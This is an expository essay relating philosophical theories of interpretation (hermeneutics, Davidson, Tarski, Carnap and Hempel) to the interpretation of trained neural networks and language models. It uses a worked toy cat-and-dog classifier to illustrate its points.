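# The Concept of Interpretation in Philosophy and the Interpretation of Machine Learning Models

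## What does it mean to interpret something, and what is there to interpret in a machine learning model?

To interpret something is to assign it meaning, content or significance, and the result is also called an interpretation. Judges interpret statutes, physicists interpret equations, and travellers interpret remarks in languages they barely speak. When computer scientists speak of interpreting a machine learning model, they roughly mean coming to understand how a system that learned from data arrives at its outputs. Philosophers have worked on interpretation for much longer, but in mostly separate traditions that disagree about what an interpreter produces and what makes the result correct. Anyone who claims to have interpreted a model takes a position on both questions, even if unknowingly.

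### The activity and its product

The philosopher Machamer (2010), in *Some Cogitations on Interpretations*, distinguished the act of interpreting from the interpretation it produces. He thought the two were closely linked, since people usually interpret in order to have an interpretation, but he warned that some statements make sense when applied to the act and not to the product. For example, an act of interpreting can take an afternoon, follow a method or be careless, while an interpretation can be false or be reached by two people in different ways. This distinction matters in machine learning because researchers can apply a respectable technique carefully and still end up with a false account of their model.

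Machamer broke a complete interpretation into eight components: an object, an interpreter, a purpose, the interpreter's earlier experience and learning, a method, a context, a product, and criteria of success. The interpreter's success depends partly on her purpose. Some purposes have little to do with knowledge, such as Machamer's example of interpreting a professor's remarks just to impress one's friends. On his view, the criteria of success change over history and never become certain, but they do not vary from person to person.

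Not every statement about an object is an interpretation of it. Goldman (1998), in *Interpretation and description*, gave an example from music. A listener who points out that a passage leads back to the home key is describing the passage, while a listener who explains it as a bridge has begun to interpret it. Goldman conceded that the line between the two is sometimes fine. The distinction matters for machine learning because a model consists of numbers that anyone with access can describe perfectly but that may still be hard to interpret.

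### Three traditions

Hermeneutics is the study of interpretation, originally of texts, and biblical studies, law and medicine are among the disciplines that have relied on it (George, 2025, *Hermeneutics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Logicians and philosophers of science use "interpretation" for whatever connects the symbols of a formal language to things, because a string of symbols means nothing until someone interprets it (Lutz, 2024, *The Received View and Its Images*). Philosophers of language, following Donald Davidson, have asked how an interpreter could work out what a speaker means without a shared language or a translator. Davidson called this task radical interpretation.

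| Tradition | What people interpret | What they produce | What makes the result correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Writings and other human artefacts | A reading, that is, an account of what the text means | Disputed: the writer's intention, the reader's response, or the text itself |
| Formal languages and scientific theories | Symbols that have no meaning of their own | A structure: a set of objects with the relations and named items that the symbols stand for | The structure makes the theory's sentences true and keeps the meanings that its observational terms already have |
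| Speakers | The utterances of someone whose language the interpreter does not know | A theory of the conditions under which each of the speaker's sentences is true | Fit with the objects and events that make the sentences true, and with the way sentences are built from parts |

The entry for texts lists rival standards because the matter is unsettled. In *The Predicaments of Interpretation*, Dickman (2023) identifies those three as the main options in earlier work but prefers a fourth, which puts the questions a reader brings first. Mantzavinos (2019) argued that evidence can test a reading of a text, and that interpreting texts can therefore be as objective as science. The standard for speakers comes from Davidson's programme. As *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) summarises it, the interpreter forms hypotheses about the speaker's language and then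 checks them against evidence from the outside world.

Someone who interprets a formal language gives meaning to marks that had none, and has some freedom to choose that meaning. Lutz describes a method in which the interpreter first fixes what the observational terms refer to, then admits every structure that agrees with this choice and makes the theory's sentences true. Often several structures qualify, and then the remaining terms have only what the philosopher Carl Hempel called a partial interpretation. The interpreter of a foreign speaker has no comparable freedom, at least on the ordinary view, because the speaker's words already meant something.

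Lutz also wrote the entry "Interpretation" for *The SAGE Encyclopedia of Theory in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics* (2023). The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) lists the entry in its bibliography.

### What a trained model is

In machine learning, a model is the system that results from training. Logicians also use the word for a structure that makes a set of sentences true, but here "model" always means the trained system. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz 2024) gives the example of a system that learns to name the animals in pictures. A simplified version of that task is small enough to work through by hand.

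Suppose a neural network has to tell cats from dogs. For each animal it receives two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how pointed the ears are and one for how long the snout is. These are its inputs; a real image classifier would receive the values of many thousands of pixels. The network has two internal units, or neurons, A and B. Each neuron multiplies every input by a fixed number, a weight, and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, the neuron replaces it with zero. Writing *e* for the ear score and *s* for the snout score, let the two sums be:

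- Neuron A: 2*e* − *s*
- Neuron B: 3*s* − *e*

The network outputs "cat" if A ends up with the larger value and "dog" otherwise. For an animal with ears at 0.9 and snout at 0.2, neuron A computes 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. Neuron B computes 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, which becomes 0. The values 1.6 and 0 are the network's activations for this animal, and the output is "cat". An animal with ears at 0.3 and snout at 0.8 produces activations of 0 and 2.1, and the output is "dog". The weights (2, −1, 3 and −1) were the same for both animals, while the activations changed with the input.

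An optimisation algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights of a real network. It measures the network's errors on a large set of examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors. Developers then test the network on examples kept out of training. No engineer decided that neuron A should stand for anything, so an interpreter cannot settle what it stands for by asking what its maker intended, which is what many readers of a text would ask first.

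A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is the same general kind of network, but vastly larger. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how it works in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". To write at length, it adds a likely token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Developers train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

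A model's training objective does not fully describe what the model does. Millière and Buckner call confusing the two the redescription fallacy, and an example is concluding that a language model only predicts tokens because it was trained to predict them. Similarly, our toy network was trained to reduce its errors on cats and dogs, but nobody could work out what neuron A computes from that fact alone.

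### Five things to interpret

A researcher who says she has interpreted a model may have interpreted any of at least five things, and her claim means something different in each case.

She may have interpreted one output, by explaining why the network output "cat" for the animal with ears at 0.9 and snout at 0.2. A reasonable answer is that its ears were pointed enough, because with the same snout and an ear score below about 0.27, the output would have been "dog". This answer applies only to that case. For an animal with a snout at 0.6, the ear score would have to exceed 0.8. Räz observes that many familiar techniques for explaining models also account for a particular output of a trained model. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to the result.

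A claim about behaviour is broader, because it describes the pattern of outputs across inputs. In the toy case, the network outputs "cat" exactly when three times the ear score is greater than four times the snout score. When both activations are positive, A exceeds B by (2*e* − *s*) − (3*s* − *e*) = 3*e* − 4*s*, and the same rule holds when one activation is zero. An observer could find this rule by trying out inputs, without access to the weights. But the rule doesn't describe how the network computes its output. A simpler network without A and B, which computed 3*e* − 4*s* in a single step, would give each animal the same label as this one does.

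The pattern is harder to establish in language models because different rules agree on most of the easy cases. A model that matches the verb to its subject and a model that matches it to the nearest noun will both write "the keys are". Linguists therefore test models on sentences like the one about the cabinet, where the nearest noun is singular and the subject is plural. Millière and Buckner report many such studies, which suggest that modern models track the grammatical subject. They also cite an experiment in which models trained only on sentences with the subject and verb side by side still chose the right verb when many words came between them. This is good evidence about behaviour, though Millière and Buckner caution that a model can also succeed on a test for the wrong reasons.

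An internal state is a different object of interpretation. "Neuron A has an activation of 1.6" is a description in Goldman's sense. "Neuron A detects cats" is an interpretation, but not a very good one, because for an animal with ears at 0.5 and snout at 0.4, A has an activation of 0.6 and the network outputs "dog". "Neuron A detects pointed ears" is no better, since A is also active when the ears score 0.2 and the snout 0.1. A responds to an ear score more than half as large as the snout score, a condition English has no word for.

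Researchers look for such contents in large networks with tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders. Probes are small classifiers trained to read a property off the activations. Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as combinations of a few features, which people then label. Millière and Buckner stress that reading a property off the activations yields only a correlation, which can show that the information is present but not whether the network uses it. A stronger test is to interfere with the network. In one study they cite, researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, and the model became worse at choosing the verb.

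Interpreting the whole computation requires more than any of this. A researcher has to identify the parts that matter, say what each contributes, and show how they produce the output together. Mechanistic interpretability, the research programme that explains models by their internal mechanisms, aims to do this. A mechanism in this sense, which comes from a 2000 paper by Machamer and colleagues, is an organised system of components whose activities and interactions produce a phenomenon. In practice the mechanism is usually a circuit, a part of the network responsible for one task, and researchers have found circuits for subject–verb agreement. Even a complete explanation of one circuit leaves most of a language model uninterpreted, because the same network also translates, writes code and answers questions about history.

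Finally, one can interpret the words that a language model writes. Suppose a user asks a chatbot why it chose "are", and the chatbot replies that "keys" is plural. A reader can understand the reply as a correct remark about grammar without knowing anything about networks. The reply can also be read as a claim about the activations that led to "are", and that claim could be false. The model produced the reply as it produces all its text, by computing one likely token after another, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that the reply matches the earlier computation. An interpretation is faithful if it matches how the model produced its output. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

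These five do not cover everything people do with models. Räz distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something else. A zoologist who studied our toy network to learn how cats differ from dogs would be using the network as an instrument to interpret animals.

### Discovering or supplying

Machamer ended his essay with a contrast that applies to all five. Evidence that an interpretation is legitimate comes mostly from the object itself, whereas evidence that it is effective comes from the people it affects and whether it changes what they think or do. An interpretation can be effective without being legitimate. An engineer who labels neuron A a "cat detector" may remember the label easily and even work faster because of it, although the neuron's activations don't fit the label.

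The view that only legitimacy counts, and that to interpret is to find out what is there, is open to dispute even for ordinary conversation, where it seems most secure. In *Understanding Interpretation*, a seminar talk at Uppsala, Peet (2024) argued against what he called the easy answer, that a person who interprets an utterance is trying to discover its meaning. He proposed instead that interpretation is "a form of normative sense-making". If he is right about utterances, which at least have a speaker, the case for pure discovery looks weaker still for a neuron that nobody designed to mean anything.

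An interpretation of a model may discover something in the model, supply something useful to the interpreter, or do both. If interpretations only discover, at least one of two conflicting accounts of neuron A is mistaken, and better experiments might reveal which. If they only supply something useful, both accounts may be acceptable for different purposes, and neither can be called mistaken. If they do both, anyone who offers an interpretation should say which parts of it evidence from the model could disprove. For neuron A, such evidence could disprove the inequality between the ear score and the snout score, but it may not be able to show that the word "cat" is wrong.

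## What did the interpretation of texts teach about understanding?

Readers of scripture, law and poetry disagreed over whether interpreters discover meaning or supply it long before anyone asked what a neuron represents. Hermeneutics began as an attempt to give these readers reliable rules. By the twentieth century, hermeneutic philosophers had turned it into a theory of what understanding is, and the most influential of them doubted that rules could guarantee understanding.

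### From rules of reading to a theory of understanding

Aristotle's *On Interpretation* is mostly about statements and has little to do with reading. *Hermeneutics and the Ancient Philosophical Legacy* (Backman, 2016) explains that the Greek word *hermēneia* in this work means putting something into words. Aristotle held that written marks stand for spoken sounds, and spoken sounds for experiences in the soul. Marks and sounds differ between peoples, but he took the experiences to be the same for everyone. On this view, interpretation is not a deep problem, because a listener only has to translate the words back into thoughts that anyone could have.

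Greek readers had trouble with Homer because his gods behave badly. From the sixth century BCE, some of them defended him by allegory, treating the gods as names for physical elements or virtues. Backman notes that these readers still treated Homer as if he were their contemporary. The distance between an old text and its reader became a problem in its own right only much later.

The Lutheran theologian Johann Conrad Dannhauer gave the discipline its name in a 1630 textbook. According to Mantzavinos, Dannhauer wanted to supplement Aristotle's logic with a method for distinguishing the true meaning of a text on any subject from a false one. Friedrich Schleiermacher later wrongly claimed that no such general discipline had existed before his own work in the early nineteenth century.

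Schleiermacher's lasting contribution was to separate two sides of interpretation, each of which informs the other. The grammatical side covers what the language contributes to the meaning, and the psychological side covers what the author's mind contributes, which shows mainly in style. A reader of an old letter may need grammatical interpretation to learn that "nice" once meant "foolish", and psychological interpretation to judge whether the writer was teasing. George adds that Schleiermacher expected readers of difficult texts to misunderstand them at first, and thought the task of reconstructing their meaning was endless.

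Wilhelm Dilthey used hermeneutics to defend history and the other human sciences against the charge that they fell short of natural science. He argued that natural scientists explain outer events, while human scientists understand lived experience. *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI* (Demichelis, 2024) illustrates the contrast with a castle. One can explain how the builders put it up and what materials they used, but understanding it requires knowing why they wanted a castle in that place at that time. Dilthey thought historians could recover such reasons because people leave public expressions of their experience in texts, artworks and institutions.

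Martin Heidegger moved the subject away from method by arguing in *Being and Time* (1927) that understanding is part of how human beings exist. Before a person deliberately interprets anything, she already has a practical grasp of her situation and some sense of what is relevant in it. Hans-Georg Gadamer, his student, called these prior assumptions "prejudices" and stressed that people inherit most of them. He held that prejudices limit what a reader can understand but also make understanding possible, and that no reader can become aware of all of her own.

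Jürgen Habermas objected that inherited assumptions may include ideology, so a reader who relies on tradition could mistake an effect of old power relations for an insight. Gadamer replied that no critic stands outside tradition, and that good interpreters keep asking which of their prejudices still hold. He was probably right that critics also start from inherited assumptions, but his reply does little to help a reader identify which of her assumptions are misleading her.

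### The hermeneutic circle

If readers always start from assumptions, interpretation seems circular. The philologist Friedrich Ast described the oldest version of this circle in 1808, in which a reader understands the whole of a text through its parts, and the parts through the whole. Suppose a story opens with the sentence "He fed her cat food."

1. The reader guesses at the whole. People often look after their neighbours' pets, so she assumes that the story is about a man minding a woman's cat.
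2. She uses this guess to settle the parts. "Her" refers to the owner, "cat" to the animal, and "food" to what it ate. Everything fits.
3. She reads on: "She asked him for the recipe." Cats don't ask for recipes, and their owners seldom want one for something out of a tin.
4. She revises the whole. The man served the woman cat food and passed it off as dinner. Now "her" refers to the person who ate, and "cat" goes with "food".
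5. The new guess changes what she expects. She waits for the woman to find out. If the next page describes how the man cooks for a cat with a delicate stomach, she will have to revise again.

An argument is viciously circular when its premises depend on the conclusion it is meant to prove. The reader's guess about pet-minding was not such a premise, since she gave it up. The guess influenced how she took the words but not which sentence came next, and that sentence fitted a different guess better. Mantzavinos argues more generally that the circle involves neither a circular proof nor a circular definition. He regards it as an ordinary search process that begins when a reader doesn't immediately understand an expression, and that psychologists can study.

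This protection is incomplete, because a stubborn reader could have kept the pet-minding interpretation at step 3 by supposing that the man makes his own cat food and the owner wants to do the same. Whether the recipe counts as evidence against her interpretation depends on what else she believes. The philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller argued that astronomers face a similar difficulty in separating the facts in an observation from the background theory, and that inquirers can resolve it only by agreeing, through critical discussion, on what to treat as fact. The circle becomes vicious in practice when an interpreter explains away every surprise.

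### What makes a reading correct

If the story had stopped after its opening sentence, both readings would have remained possible. The American critic E. D. Hirsch held that the author's intention would decide between them. He distinguished a text's meaning, which the author fixed by using those words, from its significance, which is how that meaning relates to a reader, a situation or anything else. Significance changes constantly. For example, the philosopher Schelling came to reject everything he had written before 1809. Hirsch pointed out that if the meaning of those works had changed along with Schelling's opinions, Schelling would have had nothing to reject.

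William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley had already attacked the appeal to intention in 1946. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation*, they posed a dilemma. If an author carried out her intention, readers can find it in the work and do not need her diaries. If she failed, the diaries describe a plan that the work does not fulfil. Either way, evidence from outside the work does not settle what it means. Anti-intentionalists hold that the conventions of language and art settle it instead. In Beardsley's example, a statue of a man in a cage may symbolise human destiny because of what confinement conventionally suggests, whatever the sculptor says about it.

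Hirsch answered that conventions often permit several meanings, as in "He fed her cat food". Beardsley thought the coherence of the whole work would usually leave only one. His reply is fair when the reader has more of the story, but it doesn't help with the sentence alone.

Irony is a harder case for the anti-intentionalist. Many of the first readers of Daniel Defoe's pamphlet *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters* took it for a sincere attack on the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. It seems to have been ironic because Defoe intended it to be. Beardsley replied that an ironic text must at least give readers a chance to notice the irony. But the fact that readers can take a text ironically does not show that the ironic reading is correct.

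Several later positions combine intention with convention. Moderate intentionalists hold that a work means what its author intended if convention permits that meaning. If it doesn't, they fall back on convention and perhaps context. Hypothetical intentionalists hold that the meaning is the best hypothesis a suitable audience could form about the author's intention from public information. In one variant, the intention belongs to an imagined author whom the interpreter constructs from the work itself.

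Gadamer rejected the aim Hirsch took for granted. In George's example, a reader of Thucydides may come to see that prudent reasoning cannot always stop a war. She takes this as a claim that might be true of politics now, and she can agree or disagree with it. For Gadamer, understanding is this engagement with the subject matter, and reconstructing what Thucydides had in mind is not enough. He did not expect readers to reach one final reading, because they come from different situations and every interpretation remains open to further questions.

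In *Interpretation*, Weberman (2021) draws on Gadamer to argue that a historical event can have several true interpretations while other interpretations of it are false. One historian might interpret a war as a failure of diplomacy and another as the outcome of a trade rivalry, and both could be right. A historian whose interpretation depends on a forged letter would still be wrong.

### Whether interpretation needs its own method

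Dilthey's contrast between explaining and understanding suggests that people who study texts need a different method from scientists. By contrast, an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Spinoza drew an analogy in 1670 between understanding nature and understanding Scripture, because in both the parts depend on the whole and the whole on the parts. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill defended a single method for all the sciences.

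Mantzavinos has worked out how such a method would apply to texts. An interpreter states a hypothesis about what a text means, derives consequences from it and checks them against evidence, such as the author's other works, biographical facts and how often certain words occur. She then compares the hypothesis with its rivals. The reader of the cat food story did this informally when she reached the word "recipe".

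A known weakness of the method is that evidence supporting a hypothesis also supports the same hypothesis with an irrelevant claim added. Evidence for "he served the woman cat food" therefore also supports "he served the woman cat food, and he was born in Lisbon." Mantzavinos relies on critical discussion among interpreters to remove such additions, which is a reasonable safeguard that scientists need too.

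Scientific practice also weakens the contrast. Demichelis draws on the philosopher Don Ihde's observation that scientists have to interpret the images their instruments produce. The 2019 picture of a black hole, for instance, was constructed from the data of eight radio telescopes. The French philosopher Paul Ricœur held that interpreting a text requires both explanation and understanding. As Razeghi (2026) summarises his view in *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, a reader explains a text by working out its internal organisation and understands it by engaging with what it is about.

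Weberman nevertheless thinks the distinction between interpretation and explanation is worth keeping. The two can still differ in the questions they answer. A reader may learn from a printer's records why the word "recipe" appears on a page, but not what the woman wanted. The reader can ask both questions about the same page and test the answers in much the same way.

### Hermeneutics applied to machine learning

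Gadamer's claim that nobody interprets without prior assumptions has a counterpart in the pictures researchers make of neural networks. In *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, Offert (2017) identified two layers of interpretation that such pictures contain before anyone looks at them. One is dimensionality reduction, in which a researcher compresses a network's activations, which may be a list of thousands of numbers, into the two or three dimensions needed to make them visible.

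The other layer is regularisation, which means adding constraints that favour some results over others. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers can have a program adjust an image to maximise the neuron's activation. Without constraints the result is often noise, so they add a preference for images that resemble natural ones.

Neuron A in the cat-and-dog network shows how much this can matter. A computes 2*e* − *s*, so its activation is highest when the ear score is 1 and the snout score is 0, which describes an animal with no snout. A researcher who wants a realistic picture might exclude snout scores below 0.2. Her program would then return a picture with pointed ears and a very short snout, which would have an activation of 1.8 and look like a cat. She might well take this as support for calling A a cat detector, although her own constraint made the picture more catlike.

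Offert's example was a Yahoo network that separated pornographic images from workplace-safe ones. Gabriel Goh generated images that the network scored as least pornographic, and these showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery. Goh inferred that the developers had probably used such scenes as negative examples in training. Without the training data this is only a plausible guess, but it would explain why a category defined as "not pornography" had acquired such specific content. Gadamer thought readers could never list all their prejudices. The assumptions Offert describes are easier to examine, because a researcher can change a constraint in the code and see whether the picture changes.

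According to Demichelis, a chatbot interprets a request in ordinary language, and people interpret the result. He also claims that nobody can determine exactly why such software produces a given output. He prefers the word "interpretability" to "explainability" because the available techniques give only estimates. But he misplaces the ambiguity, which lies in choosing which shorter description of the model's arithmetic to accept. The arithmetic itself is as definite in a language model as in the toy network.

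He argues that machines understand nothing because understanding involves a feeling of things falling into place. But the reader of the cat food story could have had that feeling at step 2, when everything fitted but her interpretation was wrong. The feeling may contribute something to understanding, but it does not make an interpretation correct.

*The Metaphysics We Train* (Shakeri, 2026) applies Heidegger's ideas to the training of neural networks. Heidegger argued that Newton had to conceive of nature as a mathematical order in space and time before he could measure any force. Shakeri calls such a framework a projection and finds one in every trained network. Unlike Newton's, a network's projection emerges during training from the data and the network's design, without anyone formulating or debating it.

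One of his examples is persuasive even without Heidegger's ideas. A model that learns to minimise squared error will predict the average outcome, even when outcomes fall into two separate groups. If half of a set of similar patients recover in two days and the other half in ten, the model predicts six days for each of them, although none of them recovers in six days.

Shakeri also argues that interpretability research shows what matters within a model's framework but never goes beyond that framework. He calls his reading an interpretive mapping and does not attribute human existence to machines. He also does not offer it as a rival to statistical explanations of why models fail. This caution makes the reading hard to test, because no discovery about the cause of a failure would count against it. It is most useful for identifying specific choices, such as the squared-error rule, that engineers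 might otherwise treat as neutral.

*Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) describes self-attention, which language models use to relate each token to others in the text, as the hermeneutic circle in action. The comparison is only partly right for models like the one behind ChatGPT, where the activations for each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. When such a model reaches the word "recipe", it cannot revise its activations for "cat", so it has to work out the new reading in the activations for later tokens. A model that writes out its reasoning can restate the earlier sentence, which is closer to rereading it.

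### How far a network resembles a text

Nobody meant anything by the weights of a trained network, so Hirsch's standard cannot apply to them. The anti-intentionalists' standard does not apply either, because it depends on shared conventions. English speakers have conventions for using the word "cat", and people who look at statues have expectations about cages. But no community uses an activation of 1.6 to mean anything, so in this respect neuron A is less like a text than an anonymous poem is.

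The circle of whole and parts does apply to neural networks. Neuron A counts towards "cat" only because the network outputs "cat" when A is larger than B. If the rule were reversed, the same activations in A would count towards "dog". An interpreter therefore needs some idea of the whole network to interpret A, and needs to examine A and B to interpret the whole. She has an advantage over readers of Thucydides because she can alter one part and run the network again.

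The texts that a language model learned from had authors, who meant what they wrote and, as Kommers and colleagues point out, often disagreed. Training adjusts the same weights on all of these texts, so a weight does not express any one author's intention. The history of the data can still help an interpreter. Demichelis recommends studying models as products of a particular society, and he quotes the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's remark that even nonsensical outputs tend to follow the pattern of historical prejudices. Dilthey's kind of understanding applies here because people chose the data for reasons, as Yahoo's developers presumably did if they used pastoral scenes. Knowing those reasons may help explain a pattern in the outputs, but it does not show how the network computes them.

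A model's outputs are the closest match to a text because they consist of words with conventional meanings. Scholars disagree about whether these outputs mean anything without an author who intended the meaning. In 1982 the literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued in "Against Theory" that a text's meaning is identical to what its author intended. *Against Theory, now with bots! On the Persistent Fallacy of Intentionless Speech* draws on their work to criticise two legal scholars who would protect machine speech for its value to its recipients. *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, by contrast, treats the success of language models as support for the view that meaning is collective and does not come from individual authors.

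Razeghi reviews similar disagreements among writers on hermeneutics. Maciag holds that every meaningful text is autonomous, whatever its origin, although he concedes that machine-written text lacks much of the context that readers usually rely on. Pinell, following Gadamer, argues that language models have not acquired language, because they have no world, community or tradition. Razeghi treats model outputs as candidate readings and attributes understanding only to the people who assess them. Bunz (2026) argues in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things* that the way language models calculate meaning differs fundamentally from what literary theories describe, even where the two look alike.

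Suppose a chatbot writes only "He fed her cat food." If the chatbot has no intentions, a strict intentionalist must conclude that the sentence has no meaning, which is hard to accept because any English speaker can find two meanings in it. An anti-intentionalist can accept both readings but has no way to choose between them. Someone who imagines an author for the sentence may be able to choose, but that choice would not be evidence about what happened inside the model. If she asked the chatbot which reading it meant, its answer would be another output to interpret, and it might not accurately describe how the model produced the sentence.

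## How do formal languages and scientific theories get their interpretation?

English speakers can find two meanings in "He fed her cat food" because they already use its words in settled ways. The symbols of a formal language have no prior use, so a logician has to assign them something to stand for. Logicians call this assignment an interpretation, using the word for the product rather than the activity. We can therefore use formal languages to test how much someone who knows which sentences are true also knows about what the symbols stand for.

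### Tarski's definition

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski gave the standard account of how an interpretation makes sentences true or false. An interpretation in his sense has a domain, which is a set of objects. It assigns each name one object from the domain and each predicate a set of such objects. If a predicate relates two things, as "is north of" does, the interpretation assigns it a set of ordered pairs instead. The domain and the assignments together form a structure.

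Truth builds up from the simplest sentences:

- A sentence that applies a predicate to a name is true if the named object belongs to the predicate's set.
- "Not S" is true if S is false, and "S and T" is true if both S and T are true.
- "Something is F" is true if at least one object in the domain belongs to F's set, and "Everything is F" is true if all of them do.

In a domain that contains only Paris and Rome, let *p* name Paris, let *r* name Rome, and let F hold of Paris only. Then F(*p*) and "Something is F" are true, while F(*r*) and "Everything is F" are false. F need not mean "is in France", because the definition allows F to be assigned any set of things in the domain.

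### The permutation argument

Now swap the two cities wherever they occur in the interpretation.

| | Original interpretation | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| *p* names | Paris | Rome |
| *r* names | Rome | Paris |
| F holds of | Paris only | Rome only |
| F(*p*) | True, because Paris is in F's set | True, because Rome is in F's set |
| F(*r*) | False, because Rome is not in F's set | False, because Paris is not in F's set |

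Every name now refers to a different city, yet no sentence has changed its truth value, because the change to F cancelled out the change to the names. If we had swapped the names and left F alone, F(*p*) would have become false.

The same thing happens in richer languages. Suppose we add a predicate N for "is north of", which holds of the pair (Paris, Rome). After the swap it holds of (Rome, Paris), and N(*p*, *r*) is still true. An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching between the objects of two structures, where a predicate holds of objects in one structure exactly when it holds of their matches in the other. *Structure and Equivalence* (Dewar, 2020) states that, in general, isomorphisms preserve the truth of every sentence. A language with names for ten cities therefore has 3,628,800 interpretations that agree on every truth value, one for each way of rearranging the cities.

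The formal sentences contain nothing about France. Someone who calls the swapped interpretation perverse, because F meant "is in France" and Rome is in Italy, is relying on knowledge of how people use an English phrase, which comes from outside the formal language. W. V. Quine and Davidson drew a similar conclusion about ordinary speakers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, they held that rival interpretations of a person's words always remain and that no objective criterion picks one of them.

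Outside information can narrow the possible interpretations considerably, though, even if it fixes the meaning of only one predicate. Suppose someone uses a map to fix F's set as the cities in France, which in this domain is only Paris. Since F(*p*) is true, *p* must name Paris, and since F(*r*) is false, *r* must name Rome. If the domain also contained Oslo, *p* would still have to name Paris, but *r* could name either Rome or Oslo.

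### Observational and theoretical terms

Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel divided a scientific theory's vocabulary into observational terms, such as "blue" or "heavier than", and theoretical terms, such as "mass" or "electric field". On their account, people interpret observational terms directly, by pointing or by simple measurement. Theoretical terms get their interpretation indirectly, through sentences that connect them with observational terms.

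Carnap thought that people draw the line between observational and theoretical terms where it suits their purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories*, he noted that a philosopher may count only words like "hot" as observational, while a physicist also includes a temperature of 80 degrees. He imagined a person who could only tell bright from dark, and argued that instruments could convert every other observable difference into that one. Lutz mentions Hans Reichenbach's suggestion to call observational terms "direct terms", that is, terms whose meaning nobody is currently investigating.

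In 1928 Carnap still hoped to define every scientific term explicitly in observational terms. He gave this up in the 1930s because of words for dispositions, such as "soluble". An obvious definition is that a thing is soluble if it dissolves whenever someone puts it into water. In the logic Carnap used, a statement of the form "whenever this happens, that happens" counts as true if the first never happens. By this definition, a wooden match that burns up without ever touching water would therefore be soluble.

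He replaced the definition with what he called a reduction sentence:

*If someone puts x into water at a time t, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves at t.*

This gives the right answer for anything that does go into water, and it leaves the question open for the match. But no observational phrase can now replace "soluble" everywhere. The reduction sentence also implies the factual claim that a thing which dissolves once will dissolve every other time someone puts it into water. A chemist could refute this with a salt that dissolves in a hot bath and, once recovered, stays solid in a cold one. Carnap accepted this mixture of meaning and fact because scientific laws also introduce new terms while making claims about the world. He expected scientists to add further reduction sentences as they discovered new tests, which would make a term's meaning more precise over time.

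By 1956 he had concluded that even reduction sentences were too restrictive for terms like "mass". He now required only correspondence rules, which are sentences that contain both kinds of terms and may take almost any form. One of his examples is that if one body is heavier than another, its mass is greater. He also allowed rules that hold only with a certain probability, which he considered especially important in psychology.

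### A partial interpretation at work

An example with three stones shows how such rules give a term part of its meaning. Suppose that stone *a* is heavier than *b*, and *b* is heavier than *c*. In a small theory, every stone has a positive number as its mass, and heavier stones have greater masses. An interpretation of "mass" is then any assignment of numbers to the stones that fits the theory, and many assignments do.

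Next, we add the rule that stones that balance each other on a pair of scales have equal total masses, and the observation that *a* balances *b* and *c* together. Finally, we set the mass of *c* to one unit. The table shows what happens to four candidate assignments at each step.

| Masses of *a*, *b* and *c* | Heavier stones have greater masses | *a* balances *b* and *c* | *c* has a mass of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
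| 100, 5 and 0.1 | Fits | Excluded | – |
| 6, 4 and 2 | Fits | Fits | Excluded |
| 6, 5 and 1 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 3, 2 and 1 | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Two candidates in the table remain possible, as do infinitely many others not listed there. "Mass" has a partial interpretation because the theory and the observations rule out many meanings for it but leave more than one, much as *r* could name Rome or Oslo but not Paris.

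The last column differs from the others because weighing the stones did not exclude 6, 4 and 2. These masses have the same ratios as 3, 2 and 1 and differ only in the unit. Choosing a unit is a convention, and a test in Dewar's *Equivalence and Convention* (2023) explains why. One first decides which structures represent the same state of the world, here those that differ only in the unit. Adding a statement to a theory is then a mere convention if it leads to no new conclusions about anything on which all the equivalent structures agree. Giving *c* a mass of 1 passes because it adds no information about the ratios. The statement "*b* has twice the mass of *c*" would fail because it excludes 6, 5 and 1, and another weighing could prove it false.

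Scientists can also improve a rough interpretation. Lutz recounts Carnap's example of temperature, which scientists can define as proportional to the length of a mercury column. But rulers expand in the heat, so measuring length accurately requires correcting for temperature, which seems circular. Carnap's solution was to define temperature using uncorrected lengths, and then use temperature to correct the lengths. The scientist starts from an assumption that she will later replace, like the reader who revised her first guess about the cat food.

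### What Carnap and Hempel did not claim

Critics called this account the "Received View". By the 1970s most philosophers of science had rejected it, although Lutz argues that many of them had actually rejected a different account.

Hilary Putnam attacked the division of terms into observational and theoretical in 1962. He argued that observational words also apply to things nobody can observe, as when someone speaks of a particle too small to see, and that scientists use theoretical terms to report observations. Lutz replies that Carnap was dividing terms, not objects, that he let the division vary with context, and that he never required it to match ordinary usage. The reply is fair to Carnap, but it makes the division less interesting to anyone who hoped observation would give science a permanent foundation.

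Carnap and Hempel asked only for the axioms that a particular inference required, and they freely used logics stronger than the most limited form of predicate logic. Other critics wrongly assumed that they wanted a complete set of axioms for every theory, written in that limited form. Hempel later added to the confusion by claiming that correspondence rules were supposed to be true by meaning alone. Carnap had not required this, and the example of solubility shows why he couldn't have.

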